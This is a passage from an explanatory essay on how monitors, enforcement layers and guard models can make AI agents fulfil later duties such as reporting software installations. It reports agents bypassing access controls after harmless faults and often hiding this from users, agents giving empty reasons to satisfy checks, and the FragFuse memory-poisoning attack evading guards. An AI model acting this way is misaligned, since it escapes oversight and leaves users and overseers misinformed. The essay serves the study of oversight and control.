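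Rolling back the agent can cause duplicates too. If the company restores the agent to a checkpoint, the agent loses its record of what it did afterwards, but the outside effects remain. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) warns that the agent may then repeat an action it has already taken. The record of sent notices should therefore be in the enforcement layer, where rolling back the agent can't erase it.

Most of this is easier if the system sends the notice. The enforcement layer can number each duty when the installation happens and use that number as the identifier for every attempt. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a suitable receiving system, which stores an action and its receipt together under a unique identifier, returns the receipt if the same request arrives again, and rejects a request that reuses the identifier with different content. A retry with reworded text would therefore fail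 instead of sending a second notice.

This protects the notice but not the installation. If an install call times out and the agent then downloads package X and runs it directly, the enforcement layer may treat that as a new action with a new number. A key based on the duty stays the same however the notice is worded, but the enforcement layer still has to recognise that two different actions have the same purpose.

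### Duties that need judgement

A template is enough when the duty is to report facts the system already has, but not if the officer also wants to know why the agent needed package X, what alternatives it considered or whether the installation created a new risk. The enforcement layer has no record of the agent's reasons unless the agent supplied them.

A formal rule can hide this gap. A policy author could require every notice to include some reason *r*:

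install(*p*, *h*) → ♢[0,56] ∃*r*. send(*p*, *h*, *r*)

WhyEnf can enforce this rule because any value of *r* makes it true. When its algorithm has to fill in such a value, it uses 0, so the officer would receive a notice on time with "0" as the reason.

A company can combine the two approaches by asking the agent for an explanation and having the enforcer send the template if none arrives in time. The officer then always learns about the installation, and often learns the reason. But the enforcer can't tell whether the agent's explanation is any good, so an agent can meet the requirement by writing only "needed for the task".

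Noticing that a duty has arisen sometimes takes judgement. Zhang and colleagues, who built the gate for procurement projects, also tried it on PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent can recognise from ordinary text when it is time to act. A 35-billion-parameter model scored lower when the gate enforced its own interpretation of the text than when the model had only the conversation. A duty to "notify the officer after every installation" avoids this problem because software can detect an installation. A duty to "notify the officer if anything looks suspicious" still requires judgement, and an enforcer that misjudges what is suspicious will send the wrong notices.

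## Finding and answering breaches afterwards

No enforcer can guarantee that every duty is met. Software can't supply the agent's honest reasons for installing package X, and a company can't delete records from a supplier's server. Another view is that the company should let the action go ahead instead of trying to force such duties, then check the record of what happened and respond to any breach with a repair or a penalty.

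### Replacing a duty that nobody can observe

Pretschner and colleagues worked out this approach for personal data that one organisation passes to another. They call a duty controllable if the provider has a mechanism that makes the recipient comply, such as copy-protection software. A duty is observable if the provider can find out about a breach, for instance through an audit, a trusted log or a watermark that identifies the source of an illegal copy. If a duty is neither, the provider has to trust the recipient.

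A data provider normally has to trust the recipient to delete data, because it can't look inside the recipient's systems. Pretschner and colleagues suggest weakening such a duty until the provider can observe whether the recipient has met it. For example, the recipient could be required to show that it ran the delete commands, since the provider may be able to get evidence of that.

The replacement has to meet one condition. If *o* is the original duty and *o*′ is the replacement, then

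¬*o*′ ⇒ ¬*o*

In words, anyone who breaches the replacement must also have breached the original. This protects honest recipients from false accusations, but it doesn't catch every dishonest one. A recipient can run the delete commands and keep a backup, which satisfies *o*′ and breaches *o*. It is also easy to choose a replacement that accidentally breaks this condition. If "send proof of deletion" replaces "delete the data", a recipient that deletes the data but forgets to send the proof has breached the replacement without breaching the original. The provider should therefore treat missing proof as a reason to investigate, or make sending it a separate duty.

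When an agent must delete a temporary copy of a secret key, a monitor can look for the delete command in the trace, but the agent may have saved a second copy under another name.

The provider can then respond to a breach by repairing the damage, lowering the recipient's trust rating or starting legal action. Pretschner and colleagues call such a response a compensation. They compare it to a traffic camera, which can't stop a driver from running a red light but lets the police issue a fine. Although the provider can't enforce the duty, it can enforce the compensation because it carries that out itself.

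### Acting first and reviewing later

*Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) applies a similar approach to an organisation's own users. It covers "questionable" actions, which may be justified even though they require privileges the user doesn't normally have. In one example, an employee with a deadline finds that someone has changed the printer's configuration, and the administrator is away. Under "optimistic" access control, the system lets the employee edit the configuration file and logs the change. An administrator who later disapproves can reverse the change, punish the employee or withdraw the privilege. The system still blocks actions that the policy classes as dangerous.

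Povey requires every questionable action to have a certified way of reversing it. The system must record the action and its reversal in a log that users can add to but not rewrite. The approach assumes that users mostly behave well and rarely need questionable actions, and that an administrator can repair the damage.

All three assumptions are less reliable for an agent. An attacker may have planted instructions in something the agent read. The agent can also act far more often than an employee. At one call every two seconds, it makes 43,200 calls a day, so by the time a daily review finds a mistake, the agent could have repeated it thousands of times. And although the company can usually uninstall a package, it can't undo a disclosure of information.

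Povey thought optimistic access suited health care, where time is short and people work closely together, but not accounting, where the risk of fraud is too great. Most of the evidence on how well later review works has since come from health care.

### Emergency access in hospitals

Many hospitals let staff "break the glass", which means opening a patient's record without the normal permission. The system logs the access for someone to review. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) explains that hospitals allow this because care is often unpredictable and, in a crisis, access to information matters more than privacy.

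In practice, these exceptions can become routine. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a hospital's access logs and found that staff used the exceptions too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Auditing the logs for misuse wasn't feasible because they were so large and many of the stated reasons were so uninformative.

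A hospital in Buenos Aires had similar trouble with stated reasons. Staff who didn't meet its access rules had to pick a reason from a list or type their own. Alassia, Benítez and colleagues analysed 20.5 million accesses over a year in *Validating the Access to an Electronic Health Record* and found that 15% required a reason, or more than 8,000 a day. Of the reasons staff typed, 52% were nonsense or acronyms with no clear meaning. Staff later typed fewer reasons, and the researchers suspect many had switched to "patient under my care", which took only two clicks. Most of these accesses were probably not emergencies, so the figures are better evidence of how people respond when asked for a reason than of how often emergencies occur.

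The typed reasons did help the hospital improve its rules. Nutrition staff accounted for 19% of them and billing for 12%, and the hospital planned to add such uses to its normal permissions. A company could likewise use an agent's log to find legitimate actions that its policy had left out.

A 2014 investigation by Norway's auditor general, Riksrevisjonen's *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, examined how four hospital trusts controlled access to electronic patient records. All four had procedures for routine log checks, but none carried out systematic checks on its own initiative. They made few checks, mainly at patients' request, and the auditors concluded that whether a trust discovered snooping would be almost a matter of chance. The record system also accepted any word or character as a reason for access.

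Having few enough cases to review easily doesn't guarantee a response either. According to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), patients can restrict access to their records in Australia's My Health Record system, but others can override the restrictions in an emergency. Government News reports that monthly overrides rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, and that only 8.2% of them used the function as intended. In the rest, the patient had set no restrictions to override. The auditors thought some cases might have broken the rules, but neither the agency running the system nor the health care providers had reported any to the Information Commissioner.

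Reviewers also need to know how to recognise a breach. IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, considers log checks ineffective unless the staff doing them have guidelines on what counts as unauthorised access.

Software can check every entry in an agent's log, which solves part of the workload problem. However, an agent's stated reasons may be less useful than a person's. A language model will probably write a fluent reason rather than nonsense, and a fluent reason is harder to dismiss but no easier to verify.

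### Computing a breach from the record

If a duty has a clear action and deadline, software can work out whether someone has breached it. GUCON does this with rules of the form

*cond* ⇝ **O**(*n*, *c*, *r*, *t*ₛ, *t*ₑ)

If the condition *cond* holds in the record, *n* must perform action *c* on resource *r* between times *t*ₛ and *t*ₑ. An author who wants no deadline sets *t*ₑ to ∞. For an installation *i* that finishes at time *t*, the duty could be

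**O**(ops-agent, report, *i*, *t*, *t* + 60)

Because the resource is the particular installation, two installations create two duties, and a single report can't fulfil both.

To check the duties at a given moment, the software takes all events up to then and finds every case in which the condition holds. It then labels each duty:

- **Active:** the current time is between the start time and the deadline.
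- **Not satisfied:** the duty is active and the record doesn't yet contain the required action.
- **Fulfilled:** the record contains the required action, performed within the time limit.
- **Expired:** the deadline has passed.
- **Violated:** the deadline has passed without the required action.

A duty can have more than one label at once. If the agent sends its notice at second 30, then at second 100 the duty is both fulfilled and expired.

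Akaichi and colleagues give two incompatible treatments of late performance. Under their formal definition, a duty is violated only if the record doesn't contain the required action at all. Under their algorithm, it is also violated if the action came late. The two give different results for a notice sent at second 90:

| Notice sent | State at second 70 | At second 100, by the definition | At second 100, by the algorithm |
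|---|---|---|---|
| Second 30 | Fulfilled, expired | Fulfilled, expired | Fulfilled, expired |
| Second 90 | Violated, expired | Expired | Violated, expired |
| Never | Violated, expired | Violated, expired | Violated, expired |

Under the definition, the late notice erases the violation, and the record counts as compliant again. None of the paper's ten test cases involves late performance, so they couldn't reveal the conflict. A company that wants to penalise lateness needs the algorithm's version.

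The researchers tested their software on synthetic hospital records. Its running time grew linearly as they increased the policy from 5 to 21 rules and the log from 100,000 to 1 million facts. That makes the running time for a larger log easy to predict. But the software only reports the state of each duty, so the policy author still has to decide what should happen after a violation.

### What someone owes after a breach

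A rule about what to do after breaking another rule is called a contrary-to-duty rule. Such rules are common in ordinary life, but they are surprisingly hard to write in logic. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963) with an example along these lines:

1. A man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
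3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

These statements seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Standard deontic logic, the usual logic of duties, has trouble with them. With O for "it ought to be that", *g* for "he goes" and *t* for "he tells them", they become

O*g*

O(*g* → *t*)

¬*g* → O¬*t*

¬*g*

The first two lines imply O*t*, that he ought to tell them, and the last two imply O¬*t*, that he ought not to. Standard deontic logic doesn't allow both.

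Rewriting the second or third line removes the contradiction but makes that line redundant. If the second becomes *g* → O*t*, it follows from the fourth, and if the third becomes O(¬*g* → ¬*t*), it follows from the first.

The trouble arises because the first two statements describe what should happen if everyone does their duty, while the third describes what should happen if someone doesn't. A policy engine that mixed them up could require the agent to file both an on-time report and a late one. In practice, the engine can use the deadline to avoid this. Until second 60, the agent owes an on-time notice. After that, it can no longer send one, and the engine should use the recorded breach to work out what the agent owes now.

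Some contrary-to-duty rules have no such turning point. Suppose a host must not contain unapproved software, but if it does, someone must isolate it from the network. Both duties apply until someone removes the software. The policy has to make clear that isolating the host doesn't make the software acceptable.

The same distinction separates a contrary-to-duty rule from the earlier rule "deliver the notice or remove the package". Under the earlier rule, removal is another way to comply, so an agent could fail to notify the officer 20 times and still have a clean record if it removed the package each time. Under a contrary-to-duty rule, removal repairs the damage, but the breach stays on record.

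### A chain for the missing notice

For the install rule, the policy author could write a chain of duties in which breaching one triggers the next. The times below are measured from the end of the installation.

| Time | What has gone wrong | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Second 60 | The agent hasn't sent a notice | The system records a breach and blocks new installations. The agent owes a late notice, with a reason for the delay, by second 300. |
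| Second 300 | The agent hasn't sent a late notice | The system sends the officer a template notice and alerts the engineer on call, who has 30 minutes to respond. |
| Second 2,100 | The engineer hasn't responded | The system withdraws the agent's permission to install anything until a manager restores it. |

If the agent sends the late notice at second 90, the system lifts the block on new installations, but the breach remains on record. If the mail server was down, a dispensation could cancel the penalty but still require the late notice, because the officer still needs to know about package X.

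The system carries out the last step in the chain itself, because if that step were another duty for the agent or the engineer, they could breach it too.

The chain doesn't limit what the agent does before second 60, so a fast agent could start many installations before the system detects the first breach. The author can prevent this by limiting the number of outstanding notices, for example to one.

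### Whether penalties deter an agent

Penalties work on people partly because people want to avoid them. Someone who weighs up the costs has a reason to perform a duty if

*p* × *s* > *g*

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *s* is the cost of the penalty and *g* is the gain from skipping the duty. If a hospital catches one snooper in 1,000, the penalty has to outweigh the gain more than 1,000 times. A monitor that reads every log entry can bring *p* close to 1 for duties that appear in the log.

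With an agent, the difficulty is *s*. An agent has no salary or career to lose, and it may not remember a penalty from one session to the next unless someone stores a record of it. A company can write the threat of a penalty into the agent's instructions, which might affect what the agent does, but this would still be what Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. An agent that forgot the notice would also not have considered the penalty.

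Withdrawing the permission works even if the agent is indifferent to losing it, because the enforcement point blocks the next installation. This prevents further breaches but may not deter the first, and it has no effect on an agent that has already finished installing software. The company should attach the restriction to the whole deployment, since an agent could otherwise regain its permission by restarting under a new name.

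The deployer, the organisation that runs the agent, does have something to lose, because regulators already penalise organisations for poor oversight of access. IAPP's *Norwegian DPA issues NOK 750K fine over health data mishandling* reports that Norway's data protection authority fined the hospital Sykehuset Østfold 750,000 kroner for failing to properly protect or monitor certain patient logs and for keeping data too long. The authority also concluded that the hospital had since set up adequate access control. One case can't show that fines cause such changes, but an organisation can at least respond to a fine by fixing its systems. A deployer could rewrite the agent's instructions, replace the model or have the enforcement layer send the notice.

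If the deployer also runs the monitor, a larger fine for each breach gives it more reason not to look for breaches or report them. The officer's own system should therefore keep a separate record of which notices arrived.

### Making permission depend on past duties

A company can also use an agent's record to decide how far to trust it. Baracaldo and James Joshi proposed this for human users in *Beyond Accountability* (2013). Their system gives each user a trust value based on how reliably they have fulfilled earlier duties. When a request would create a new duty, the system compares that value with how critical the duty is. A user who often leaves duties undone can therefore lose access to actions that create important ones.

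A simple version for agents could use the share of notices sent on time. Suppose an agent needs a score of at least 95% to install software. It has sent 97 of 100 notices on time, so it may install package X. If it misses the next three, its score falls to

97 / 103 = 94.2%

and the system refuses further installations. The agent can still take less critical actions that require a notice, and after 17 more notices on time its score is back to 95%. In the meantime, it could install software with prior approval.

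The score serves as a prediction, so it doesn't depend on the agent fearing a penalty. The prediction becomes less reliable the more the future differs from the past. If the company replaces the model behind the agent, the 97 successes belong to a different model, and the score should probably start again from a cautious value. A hijacked agent keeps its good score until it starts missing notices, so agents with high scores should still be subject to the other checks.

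## Letting a model judge what is owed

Timers, trust scores and chains of penalties all require a duty that somebody has written down. Suppose the agent repairing host 12 also creates a temporary administrator account, opens a port in the firewall and saves a debugging log that contains a password. The install rule only requires the agent to notify the security officer. The agent could do that on time and still leave host 12 open to anyone who finds the account, the port or the log.

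The last of the six views is that a language model should work out these duties from the situation. A guard model reads the task and the agent's trace, then lists what the agent still has to do before it can safely stop.

### Duties that nobody wrote down

The case for judgement is strongest for agents that choose their own steps, because their duties depend on steps the policy author doesn't know in advance. A good administrator who opens a port for a test closes it afterwards without needing a rule, because they understand why an open port is dangerous. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about ports, passwords and temporary accounts, so it may be able to recognise what is owed after a combination of steps that no policy author imagined.

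In October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In the accompanying *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it makes the general argument that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as interpret specific instructions. They can then use good judgement where the instructions don't cover the situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the further argument that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases its users didn't fully anticipate, where they most need its abilities.

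The same passage limits the argument. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI therefore wants the model to point out what the person may have overlooked, without treating its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have made. On host 12, that could mean telling the user about an old open port instead of assuming they would want it closed and closing it.

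According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new Spec has more guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, which would include a leftover account. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved this principle from the "root" level, which it reserves for its own rules, to a level where users can explicitly override it. A company therefore can't rely on the Spec to make its agents clean up when a user tells them not to.

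The Spec is also a target that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't fully meet yet. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that teams can only find out how closely the models follow it by checking them in use. So OpenAI has explained why models need judgement, but experiments have to test whether they recognise duties well.

### Exact rules, vague rules and prompts

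Baracaldo offers a way to decide which duties to leave to a model. The framework places each policy on two scales. The first runs from strict policies, which an author can define exactly, to fuzzy ones such as "prevent hateful speech". The second runs from hard enforcement, which is deterministic, to soft enforcement, which relies on a model and can fail by chance. (A third part of the framework covers where in the application the enforcement happens.)

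| Policy | Definition | Suitable enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Block the words on a list | Strict | A word filter (hard) |
| Prevent hateful speech | Fuzzy | A model trained to recognise it (soft) |
| Remove names and social security numbers | Strict | Pattern matching (hard) |
| Prevent sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear | Fuzzy | Adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs (soft) |
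| Restrict access to a database | Strict | An access-control engine (hard) |

The main target of the criticism is "Pretty Please" enforcement of a strict policy, such as a database restriction that exists only in a prompt. This approach seems to appeal because anyone can put any policy into a prompt. Even without an attacker, a model can break such a rule through a random error or to finish a task. Baracaldo cites an experiment by Jha and colleagues on how agents react to harmless faults such as a missing file. Agents took dangerous actions, such as bypassing access controls, in 64.7% of the runs with a simulated fault. In more than half of these failures, the agent never told the user what it had done.

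Baracaldo doesn't object to describing a rule in the prompt as guidance. Telling the agent about the 60-second notice makes sense because the agent can then plan for it, but relying on the prompt alone is a mistake.

The framework allows soft enforcement of fuzzy policies because no firmer kind is available. No deterministic method prevents sycophancy, for example, and ignoring it can endanger people. "Leave the host in a safe state" is also a fuzzy policy, so a guard model is a reasonable tool for finding the forgotten account on host 12. It is a poor tool for checking the notice, since a simple program can look that up in the log.

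Unlike a longer prompt, a separate guard model is at least a second layer of defence. Baracaldo advises against having a model guard itself, since whatever misled it as an agent could mislead it as a guard. But separate guards can fail too. An attack called FragFuse splits a forbidden instruction into pieces and mixes them with harmless text in the agent's long-term memory. It got past all three specialised guards that its developers tested it against.

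### A decrypted file left behind

Feng and colleagues give an example of a duty that arises without any written rule. It comes from the scenarios they generated to train a guard model, so it isn't a record of a real run. An invoicing tool has been cutting 64-bit invoice numbers down to 32 bits, and some invoices are missing. The agent has to repair the tool and restore the invoices from an encrypted backup. The run could go like this:

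1. On a machine reserved for the task, the agent decrypts the backup into a temporary file.
2. It repairs the tool and runs it on that file. The backup is 64 GiB, which is too big for the machine's memory, so the tool has to keep reopening the file until the recovery is over.
3. It restores the missing invoices and checks them against the backup.
4. It reports that the task is finished. The decrypted file is still there.

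The task required the decryption, so a guard that checks only for forbidden actions would not flag it. However, a later job on the same machine may run under the same operating-system account, and an attacker who controls that job could read the customers' financial records.

The agent has a duty to delete the decrypted file after step 3 is complete and before the reservation ends. Deleting it too early would ruin the recovery, while waiting until the reservation ends would let the next job read it. To recognise the duty, a guard has to combine three facts: the file contains readable customer records, the agent no longer needs it, and other jobs will be able to open it. The agent would not have this duty if the machine wiped its disk after every task.

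A policy author could write a rule for this, but the obvious one, "delete everything you decrypt", could also make the agent delete the restored invoices it has to keep.

It can also be hard to tell whether the agent has already done its duty. In another scenario from the same set, the agent switches on a debugging interface in a billing program. When it has finished, it disconnects its debugging tool but leaves on the interface, which a later job could use to run code inside the program. A guard that mistook disconnecting the tool for switching off the interface would report that nothing was left to do.

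### How often agents leave a duty undone

To estimate how common such omissions are, Feng and colleagues used SusVibes, a set of real programming tasks with separate tests for whether the code works and whether it is secure. They counted only runs that produced working code, because SusVibes can't assess the security of the others. For each of these runs that failed the security tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol read the trace and attributed the failure to a forbidden action, an unfulfilled duty or both.

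| Model behind the agent | Failed the security tests | Forbidden action | Undone duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 80.77% | 30.00% | 56.92% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.82% | 33.52% | 45.60% |

For GLM-5.3, a guard that detected every forbidden action would still miss

80.77% − 30.00% = 50.77%

of the runs, which is about 63% of the unsafe ones.

The failure rates come from tests, but a single model judged the causes, and the two causes are hard to tell apart. In one run, the agent added a "Remember me" option to Rdiffweb, a web application for managing backups. It didn't make the server reject expired sessions, so an old cookie could still log someone in. Feng and colleagues count the missing check as an undone duty. The same failure could also be described as writing login code that accepts expired cookies, which sounds more like a forbidden action. SusVibes also tests the code an agent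 writes, not the state it leaves a machine in, so these percentages don't measure how often agents forget to delete files or send notices.

### Testing whether models notice

Feng and colleagues built ObligationBench to test whether a model can read an agent's trace and find the duties the agent left undone. Agents based on four models attempted programming and terminal tasks, producing 5,684 usable traces. GPT-5.6-Sol picked out the traces that might contain duties and drafted a list of duties for each. The researchers then reran each of these tasks until GPT-5.6-Sol found nothing undone, so that they had a clean trace to pair with the faulty one.

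Two software engineers, each with more than five years of experience, independently corrected the drafts. They agreed on the complete list for 82.2% of the traces, settled the other cases by discussion and discarded ambiguous ones. Of the 240 remaining traces, 120 were clean and the other 120 contained 339 undone duties in total. Most of the duties concerned exposed data, tampering, forged identities (for example through misuse of a signing key) or access that outlasted its purpose.

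The guard receives the task and the trace, but no policy, and has to list the duties the agent hasn't yet carried out. Suppose the agent still has to delete a decrypted file, remove a temporary account and close a port. The guard lists deleting the file, which is correct, and changing the database password, which isn't necessary. Its precision is 1/2, because one of its two answers is correct. Its recall is 1/3, because it found one of the three duties. It gets no credit for an exact match, which requires the complete list and nothing else.

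The researchers tested 14 existing models as well as ObligationGuard, a guard they trained themselves. These are some of the results:

| Guard | Precision | Recall | Exact match | Clean traces wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.45% | 48.97% | 9.17% | 20.83% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 86.63% | 47.79% | 9.17% | 20.00% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90.08% | 32.15% | 10.00% | 4.17% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 40.43% | 5.60% | 0.83% | 16.67% |
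| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ObligationGuard | 82.98% | 57.52% | 21.67% | 10.83% |

Among the existing models, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best recall, finding 166 of the 339 duties (48.97%). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the best exact-match rate, but it gave a complete and correct list for only 12 of the 120 faulty traces. These models were usually right when they named a duty, so their main weakness was missing duties. The existing guard models did far worse. Llama Guard avoided false alarms only because it never reported anything. Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to safety training that concentrates on forbidden actions. They didn't test newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which might score higher.

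GPT-5.6-Sol selected the traces for ObligationBench, drafted the answers, took the test, and judged whether each guard's wording matched the answer key. The judging seems sound, because human reviewers agreed with it on 95% of a sample of 400 pairs. The selection is a bigger concern, because the engineers never reviewed traces in which GPT-5.6-Sol found no possible duty. ObligationBench may therefore leave out the duties that are hardest for a model to detect, in which case the real miss rate is higher than the measured one.

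Models also missed more when a duty arose early in the run or when several duties were outstanding together. These figures are averages over five models:

| Faulty traces | Recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| At most 4 actions after the first duty arose | 42.82% | 12.41% |
| More than 16 actions after it arose | 25.48% | 3.87% |
| One duty | 58.33% | 30.83% |
| Five duties | 23.56% | 0.00% |

This is a problem for long tasks, in which an agent can create a temporary account in the first minute and finish an hour later. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delay, because longer runs may also be more complicated or contain more duties.

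### Training a guard and acting on its advice

Feng and colleagues trained ObligationGuard from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on 40,000 artificial traces, because real traces with reliable lists of duties are expensive. GPT-5.6-Sol first planned a task and the duties that the agent would leave undone, as in the invoice example, and then wrote a trace to fit. When GPT-5.6-Sol wrote 40,000 examples without such plans, the trained model reached an exact-match rate of 8.33%, compared with 21.67% for ObligationGuard.

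Training raised the small model's recall from 15.34% to 57.52%, well above that of much larger models. The trained model, ObligationGuard, still missed 144 of the 339 duties and gave a complete and correct list for only 26 of the 120 faulty traces.

ObligationGuard's false alarms would matter more in normal use than in the benchmark, where half of the traces are faulty. Suppose an agent leaves a duty undone in 100 of 1,000 runs. ObligationGuard reported at least one undone duty in 85.83% of the faulty traces and 10.83% of the clean ones. At those rates, it would flag about 86 of the 100 faulty runs and 97 of the 900 clean ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. The actual share of false alarms could be lower, because the clean traces in ObligationBench come from tasks in which duties tend to arise.

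How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. False alarms would waste a lot of time if every alarm went to a person. Feng and colleagues instead gave the guard's list to the agent, which could then continue working. Their agent, based on Qwen3.8-27B, attempted 186 SusVibes tasks. When it first tried to finish a task, it received either no advice, a general reminder to check for security problems, or a list of duties from a guard.

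| Advice | Working and secure | Working |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 27.4% |
| General reminder | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| List from Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.4% | 25.8% |
| List from ObligationGuard | 15.1% | 26.9% |

With ObligationGuard, the number of secure solutions rose from 12 to 28. This is the strongest evidence in the study because it comes from SusVibes's own tests rather than a model's judgment. In the "Remember me" task, for example, the agent received an instruction from ObligationGuard to reject expired sessions and added the check. The general reminder, which is close to prompt-only enforcement, added only three secure solutions. ObligationGuard's advantage over Claude Opus 4.8 is only five tasks, so their order could easily change in another trial.

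The advice also broke three working solutions and made one secure solution insecure. Of the 39 solutions that had worked but were insecure, 20 stayed that way. The agent was free to ignore the list, and ObligationGuard may not have identified the right duty.

The method also depends on the agent trying to finish. If it crashes halfway through the invoice recovery, no guard reads the trace and the decrypted file stays on the machine. A company could also run the guard after every crash or at regular intervals during long tasks.

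These scores don't carry over directly to the install rule. ObligationBench covers only coding and terminal work, and its guard has to infer each duty from the task and the trace. The duty to notify the security officer is attached to a permission and has a deadline in seconds. A model can read this duty in the policy, but it still has to match each notice to the right installation and check that it came in time, which ObligationBench doesn't test.

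### Judging a trace against a written rule

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) tested something closer to it. They gave language models an explicit rule about the order of events and asked whether a complete trace satisfied the rule. Their motivating example is a rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice. The company complies whether it pays the next day or several months later, so a judge can't look only for a payment near the invoice.

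For a controlled test, they made up traces of random observations, such as a red oval with the number 19 beside a deer. A model can't guess from experience what usually follows a deer, whereas it might assume that a payment follows an invoice. Half of the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The simple version of the rule was

♢(*A* ∧ ○♢*B*)

which means that event *A* happens at some point and event *B* happens at some later step. A more complex version combined several such requirements. The models had no outside tools.

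The researchers varied the distance between *A* and *B* from 1 to 1,000 steps. On the simple rule, smaller models began to fail at a distance of about 10 and ended up with accuracy close to chance, while the largest models stayed accurate. On the complex rule, the largest models also became less accurate as the distance grew. The pattern was the same when the number of rules rose from 1 to 20, with smaller models getting worse even on simple rules and the largest getting worse on complex ones. Adding irrelevant details to each step had a similar effect.

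This supports the pattern in ObligationBench, with the advantage that Alamdari and colleagues changed one thing at a time. The exact distances will probably soon be outdated as models improve.

The simple rule in this test is easier to judge than the install rule, which requires checking every installation. Suppose an agent installs one package at step 1, sends a notice at step 3 and installs another package at step 5. If *A* is an installation and *B* is a notice, the trace satisfies the simple rule because a notice followed one installation. It breaks the install rule because no notice followed the second. The test also had no deadlines, because it used steps instead of seconds.

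Alamdari and colleagues recommend using the model only to identify which events happened at each step, and having a conventional program check their order against the rule. They compared this approach with using models as judges, on logs from agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and ran science experiments in simulated environments. Small models used this way produced more accurate audits than the largest models did as judges. Giving the judges a correct list of the events at each step didn't reliably help them, which suggests that they had more trouble following the pattern of events over time than recognising the events.

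The comparison slightly favours the combined method because the researchers computed the correct answers by running their own program on perfect event labels, while the judges read the rules in ordinary English. The judges lost marks wherever an English rule differed from its formula.

For the install rule, the model's judgement is most useful for recognising installations that bypass the installer, such as when the agent downloads software and runs it directly. A program can then start the 60-second clock. If the model doesn't recognise the installation, the clock never starts, and the program will report that the agent owes nothing.

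The decrypted file needs a different arrangement because no written rule exists for a program to check. But a company can review its guard model's reports and write rules for the duties that keep coming up. If agents often leave decrypted files on reserved machines, the company can require them to put such files in one particular folder. The system can then refuse to release a machine to the next job until that folder is empty.

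## Whether a monitor can guarantee a later duty

The folder check works because the system controls when it releases the machine. The six views differ on whether a similar check could guarantee any duty that falls due after the action. By Schneider's theorem, a monitor that can only halt the agent cannot guarantee such a duty. An enforcer that sends the notice itself helps only with duties that software can perform. Four systems built for AI agents since late 2025 address the case between these two, where the agent has to perform the duty and the monitor can check, remind and refuse.

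### Verdicts on an unfinished run

Temporal logic was first used for programs that run forever. Most agent sessions end, so all four systems apply their rules to finite traces. The install rule is

□ ∀*p*, *h*. (install(*p*, *h*) → ♢ notice(*p*, *h*))

where ♢ now means "at this step or a later one, before the trace ends". An installation with no notice after it therefore breaks the rule once the session is over.

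During the session, a monitor has to judge the run without knowing how it will continue. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use four verdicts from earlier work on monitoring:

- **Permanently satisfied:** the rule holds however the run continues.
- **Permanently violated:** the rule fails however the run continues.
- **Satisfied so far:** the rule would hold if the run ended now, but the agent could still break it.
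- **Pending:** the rule would fail if the run ended now, but the agent could still satisfy it.

On a short trace, the install rule gives these verdicts:

| Step | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the status of host 12 | Satisfied so far |
| 2 | It installs package X | Pending |
| 3 | It tests package X | Pending |
| 4 | It sends a notice about package X | Duty fulfilled, rule satisfied so far |
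| 5 | It installs package Y | Pending |
| End | The session closes | Failed |

A monitor can't reach a permanent verdict on the install rule while the agent is running, because a later notice could still fulfill the duty and another installation could create a new one. It can reach a permanent verdict of violation on "notify, then install" at the first installation without an earlier notice.

The formula matches each notice to a package and a host, but one notice could still cover two earlier installations of the same package on the same host. To prevent that, the company would have to give each installation its own duty, as in GUCON.

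A 60-second deadline would make a permanent violation possible, but the formal models of all four systems measure time in steps rather than seconds. Xiao and colleagues leave clock time out of their formal model, although their software can read the time since an event.

### What four systems do while a duty is pending

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, leave such duties until the run is over. Their software blocks a call only if the call makes a violation permanent, so a rule with an unbounded "eventually" never blocks anything. It affects only the compliance score, which is

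*C* = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

If the notice rule has a weight of 3 and all the rules together weigh 30, an agent that never sends the notice still scores 90%. The software also reports each rule separately, which is more useful to a company that needs every notice.

AgentLTL can enforce a deadline, counted in steps, while the agent is running. Its predicate WithinSteps(install, notify, 10) requires a notice within ten steps of an installation. But as the paper defines it, the predicate checks only the first installation. If the agent reports package X and then installs package Y without reporting it, the rule still passes.

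Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent expresses each rule as a contract with an assumption about the environment and a guarantee from the agent. While a notice is pending, the contract stays "active". When the session ends, ContrAgent reminds the agent of anything outstanding, and if the agent still doesn't send the notice, the contract fails. The failure shows that the agent didn't meet its duty during the run, but it doesn't cause the notice to be sent.

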